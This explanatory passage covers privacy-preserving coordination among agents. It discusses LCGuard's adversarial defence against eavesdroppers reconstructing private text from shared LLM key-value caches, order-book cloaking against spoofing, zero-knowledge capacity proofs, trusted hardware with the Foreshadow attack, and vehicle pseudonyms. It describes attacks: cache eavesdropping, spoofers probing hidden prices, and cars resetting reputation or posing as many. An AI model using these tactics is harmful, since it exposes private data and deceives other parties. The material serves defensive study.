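Tang and colleagues' eavesdropper recovered faces from image codes, and language models can leak private data in much the same way. A model stores the results of processing the text so far in a *key-value cache*. An agent can send this cache to another agent, which then continues without having to read the text itself. In one test, this took 24% of the time that exchanging text did. But the cache contains information about anything private in the text.

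Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, try to remove the private part before the agent sends the cache. They train two networks against each other. One plays the eavesdropper and learns to reconstruct the private text from the cache. The other alters the cache so as to minimise

task error − β × reconstruction error,

where β sets how much privacy matters relative to the task. The second network therefore learns to keep what the next agent needs and to remove what helps the eavesdropper.

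The table shows results for four agents that run on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and pass caches along a chain. Attack success is the share of cases in which another model judged the eavesdropper's text equivalent to the private original. The leak rate comes from the test's own privacy score.

| Protection | Attack success | Leak rate | Task accuracy | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
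| None | 87.1% | 58.0% | 72.0% | 0.78 |
| Training agents to give discreet answers | 84.5% | 18.0% | 70.0% | 0.61 |
| Adding noise to the cache | 33.2% | 15.0% | 42.0% | 0.29 |
| LCGuard | 21.6% | 19.9% | 71.0% | 0.71 |

Training agents to give discreet answers barely hindered the eavesdropper, because it reads the cache, not the answers. Adding noise helped, but it also damaged information the agents needed. LCGuard did better than noise because it learned which parts of the cache to change. Exchanging the altered caches still took only 28% as long as exchanging text.

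Here too, accuracy falls as privacy increases. In a separate comparison, raising β from 0.5 to 2 reduced attack success from 27.0% to 19.5% and task accuracy from 71.5% to 61.0%.

These results are promising but not conclusive. LCGuard has no mathematical guarantee, and a stronger eavesdropping network raised attack success from 28.5% to 36.5% at one setting. Some printed figures also look doubtful. For two other models, the attack-success rates on two different tests are identical to three decimal places, which is very unlikely for separate measurements. A company with strict secrecy requirements should keep private text out of the shared cache.

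### Hiding part of an order book

Limited disclosure can also make deception less profitable. A stock exchange publishes an *order book*, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. A spoofer places large buy orders that it intends to cancel. These lead other traders to expect the price to rise and to bid more, and the spoofer then sells to them. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) points out that this works only if traders use the book to make decisions.

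Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, tested an exchange that hides the best K price levels on each side of the book. If the offers to buy are at 100, 99, 98 and 97 and all are visible, the spoofer puts its false order at 99, just behind the best offer, where it is prominent but unlikely to be filled. If the exchange hides two levels, the highest visible offer is 98. Other traders wouldn't see a false order at 99, so the spoofer has to put it at 97, where it affects their expectations less.

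The simulated market had 64 ordinary traders and one that could spoof. The ordinary traders chose between strategies that ignored the order book and strategies that learned from it. They ordered one unit at a time, while each of the spoofer's false orders was for 200. Wang and colleagues compared an open book with books that hid one, two or four levels, in markets where the true value of the security was more or less volatile. They looked for combinations of strategies in which nobody would gain by switching strategies.

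Hiding price levels in the order book made spoofing less common in most of these markets and eliminated it in some. When volatility was low or moderate, ordinary traders earned more with one or two levels hidden than when the whole book was visible. Hiding four levels could make the book so uninformative that far fewer traders learned from it.

In the most volatile market, hiding even one level did more harm than good. Some orders became visible only after the best offers had changed. By then the security's value had moved, and the old orders could mislead traders. Honest data can therefore mislead receivers if it is delayed and they treat it as current.

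A spoofer can also probe for the hidden prices by placing small orders slightly above the visible ones. This raised its profit, but usually only if it made several attempts at a time, from 5 to 19 with the most cautious probes. Wang and colleagues argue that the effort and risk exceed the gains, partly because so many cancelled orders would attract attention. That argument is weaker if nobody is watching, since a program can place and cancel them with almost no effort.

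### Proving a figure without revealing it

Hidden data is harder for honest receivers to check. For example, a shipper with 10 pallets needs to know they will fit, but the carrier would rather not publish its exact free space. The carrier can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince the shipper that it has room for 10 pallets without revealing anything else about its free space.

Suppose the carrier has v = 12 places free. It commits to v with a formula that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers,

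C = gᵛhʳ,

where r is random and g and h are public values from a mathematical group in which nobody knows how to write h as a power of g. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. Anyone can therefore divide C by g¹⁰ to get a commitment to v − 10. The carrier then proves that v − 10 is not negative:

1. It writes v − 10 in binary, as b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂. For v = 12 the difference is 2, so the digits are 0, 1 and 0.
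2. It publishes a commitment to each digit, with a proof that the digit is 0 or 1 that doesn't reveal which.
3. The shipper's agent combines the three commitments with weights 1, 2 and 4, and checks that the result equals the commitment to v − 10.

Three binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 7, so a carrier that has committed to 9 places can't produce this proof. If trucks have at most 16 places, the shipper learns that the figure is between 10 and 16, which reveals log₂(16/7), or about 1.2 bits, instead of the 4 bits that the exact figure would reveal.

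The proof doesn't show that the committed figure is true. A false carrier without a truck can commit to 12 and prove that 12 is at least 10. To connect the number to a real truck, an inspector has to count the free places and sign the commitment. The shipper then knows that the inspector's count was at least 10, without seeing the count itself, but still has to trust the inspector.

The carrier also has to limit how many proofs it gives. A rival posing as a shipper could ask for proofs of different minimum capacities and narrow down the carrier's actual capacity, just as it could with the bands.

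### Trusted hardware

The board could also keep all posts secret from people and let only a program read them. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that shields a program's memory even from the machine's owner. The processor can produce an attestation that contains a hash of the program it is running.

Before sending anything, a carrier's agent checks that the processor's manufacturer vouches for the signing key and that the hash belongs to a matching program that someone the agent trusts has reviewed. It then encrypts the details of its free capacity so that only this program can read them. Shippers' agents do the same with their loads. The program announces the matches, but rivals never see the unmatched posts.

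This is more flexible than a zero-knowledge proof, because the program can compare many companies' data at once. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The manufacturer designed the processor correctly and kept its signing keys secret.
- Attackers can't work out the data from side effects, such as how long the program takes or which parts of memory it uses.
- The program's results don't give away too much. A rival could submit imaginary loads of different sizes and see which ones find a match.
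- The data that companies enter is true.

The assumptions about the hardware have failed before. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from processors with Intel's SGX, a widely used protected environment. With such a key, an attacker can pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one and read everything agents send it. Manufacturers can fix individual faults, but a carrier can't take back data it sent before the fix.

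### Vehicles that change their names

Connected cars broadcast their position, speed and braking several times a second so that others can avoid a collision. They leave these messages unencrypted because any nearby car has to be able to read them, but sign them to keep outsiders from injecting false ones. If a car always signed with the same key, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow it all day. Cars therefore sign with *pseudonyms*, temporary certificates that don't name the vehicle, and change them regularly.

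Suppose a car sends three false warnings of an accident and no true ones. Its beta score, the simple measure of reputation introduced earlier, falls to 1/5 = 0.2. Five minutes later, the car changes its pseudonym and its score returns to 0.5. The same change lowers the score of a car that has sent 50 correct warnings from 51/52 = 0.98 to 0.5. The privacy system supplies these new identities, whereas a cheat on the freight board has to register again to escape its record. If a car has 20 valid certificates at once, it can also pose as 20 cars and report a traffic jam on an empty road.

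Changing pseudonyms doesn't guarantee a car's privacy. If one pseudonym disappears and another appears a tenth of a second later and three metres further on, they probably belong to the same car travelling at 30 metres per second. Cars can make pseudonyms harder to link by changing them at the same time and briefly going silent. But during two seconds of silence, a car at that speed travels 60 metres without sending any warnings to other cars.

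An authority that issues the pseudonyms can restore some accountability by keeping a secret record of which ones belong to the same car. Receivers report false warnings to the authority, which stops issuing certificates to the responsible car. Drivers then have to trust the authority not to track them. Splitting the record between two organisations reduces this risk, because neither can link the pseudonyms alone.

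The authority could also put the car's reputation on each new certificate. An exact score such as 0.913 might identify the car as surely as its old name, so the certificate should state only a broad band. If 1,000 cars are split equally among four bands, each car shares its band with 249 others. Receivers lose some information about reliability, but they can still ignore cars in the lowest band.

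The freight board's operator could give carriers new pseudonyms each week in the same way, and show shippers a reputation band instead of a company name. This would make it harder for a rival to tell whose truck is half empty. But if only one company runs trucks from Leeds to Bristol on Fridays, the route and day would still identify it.
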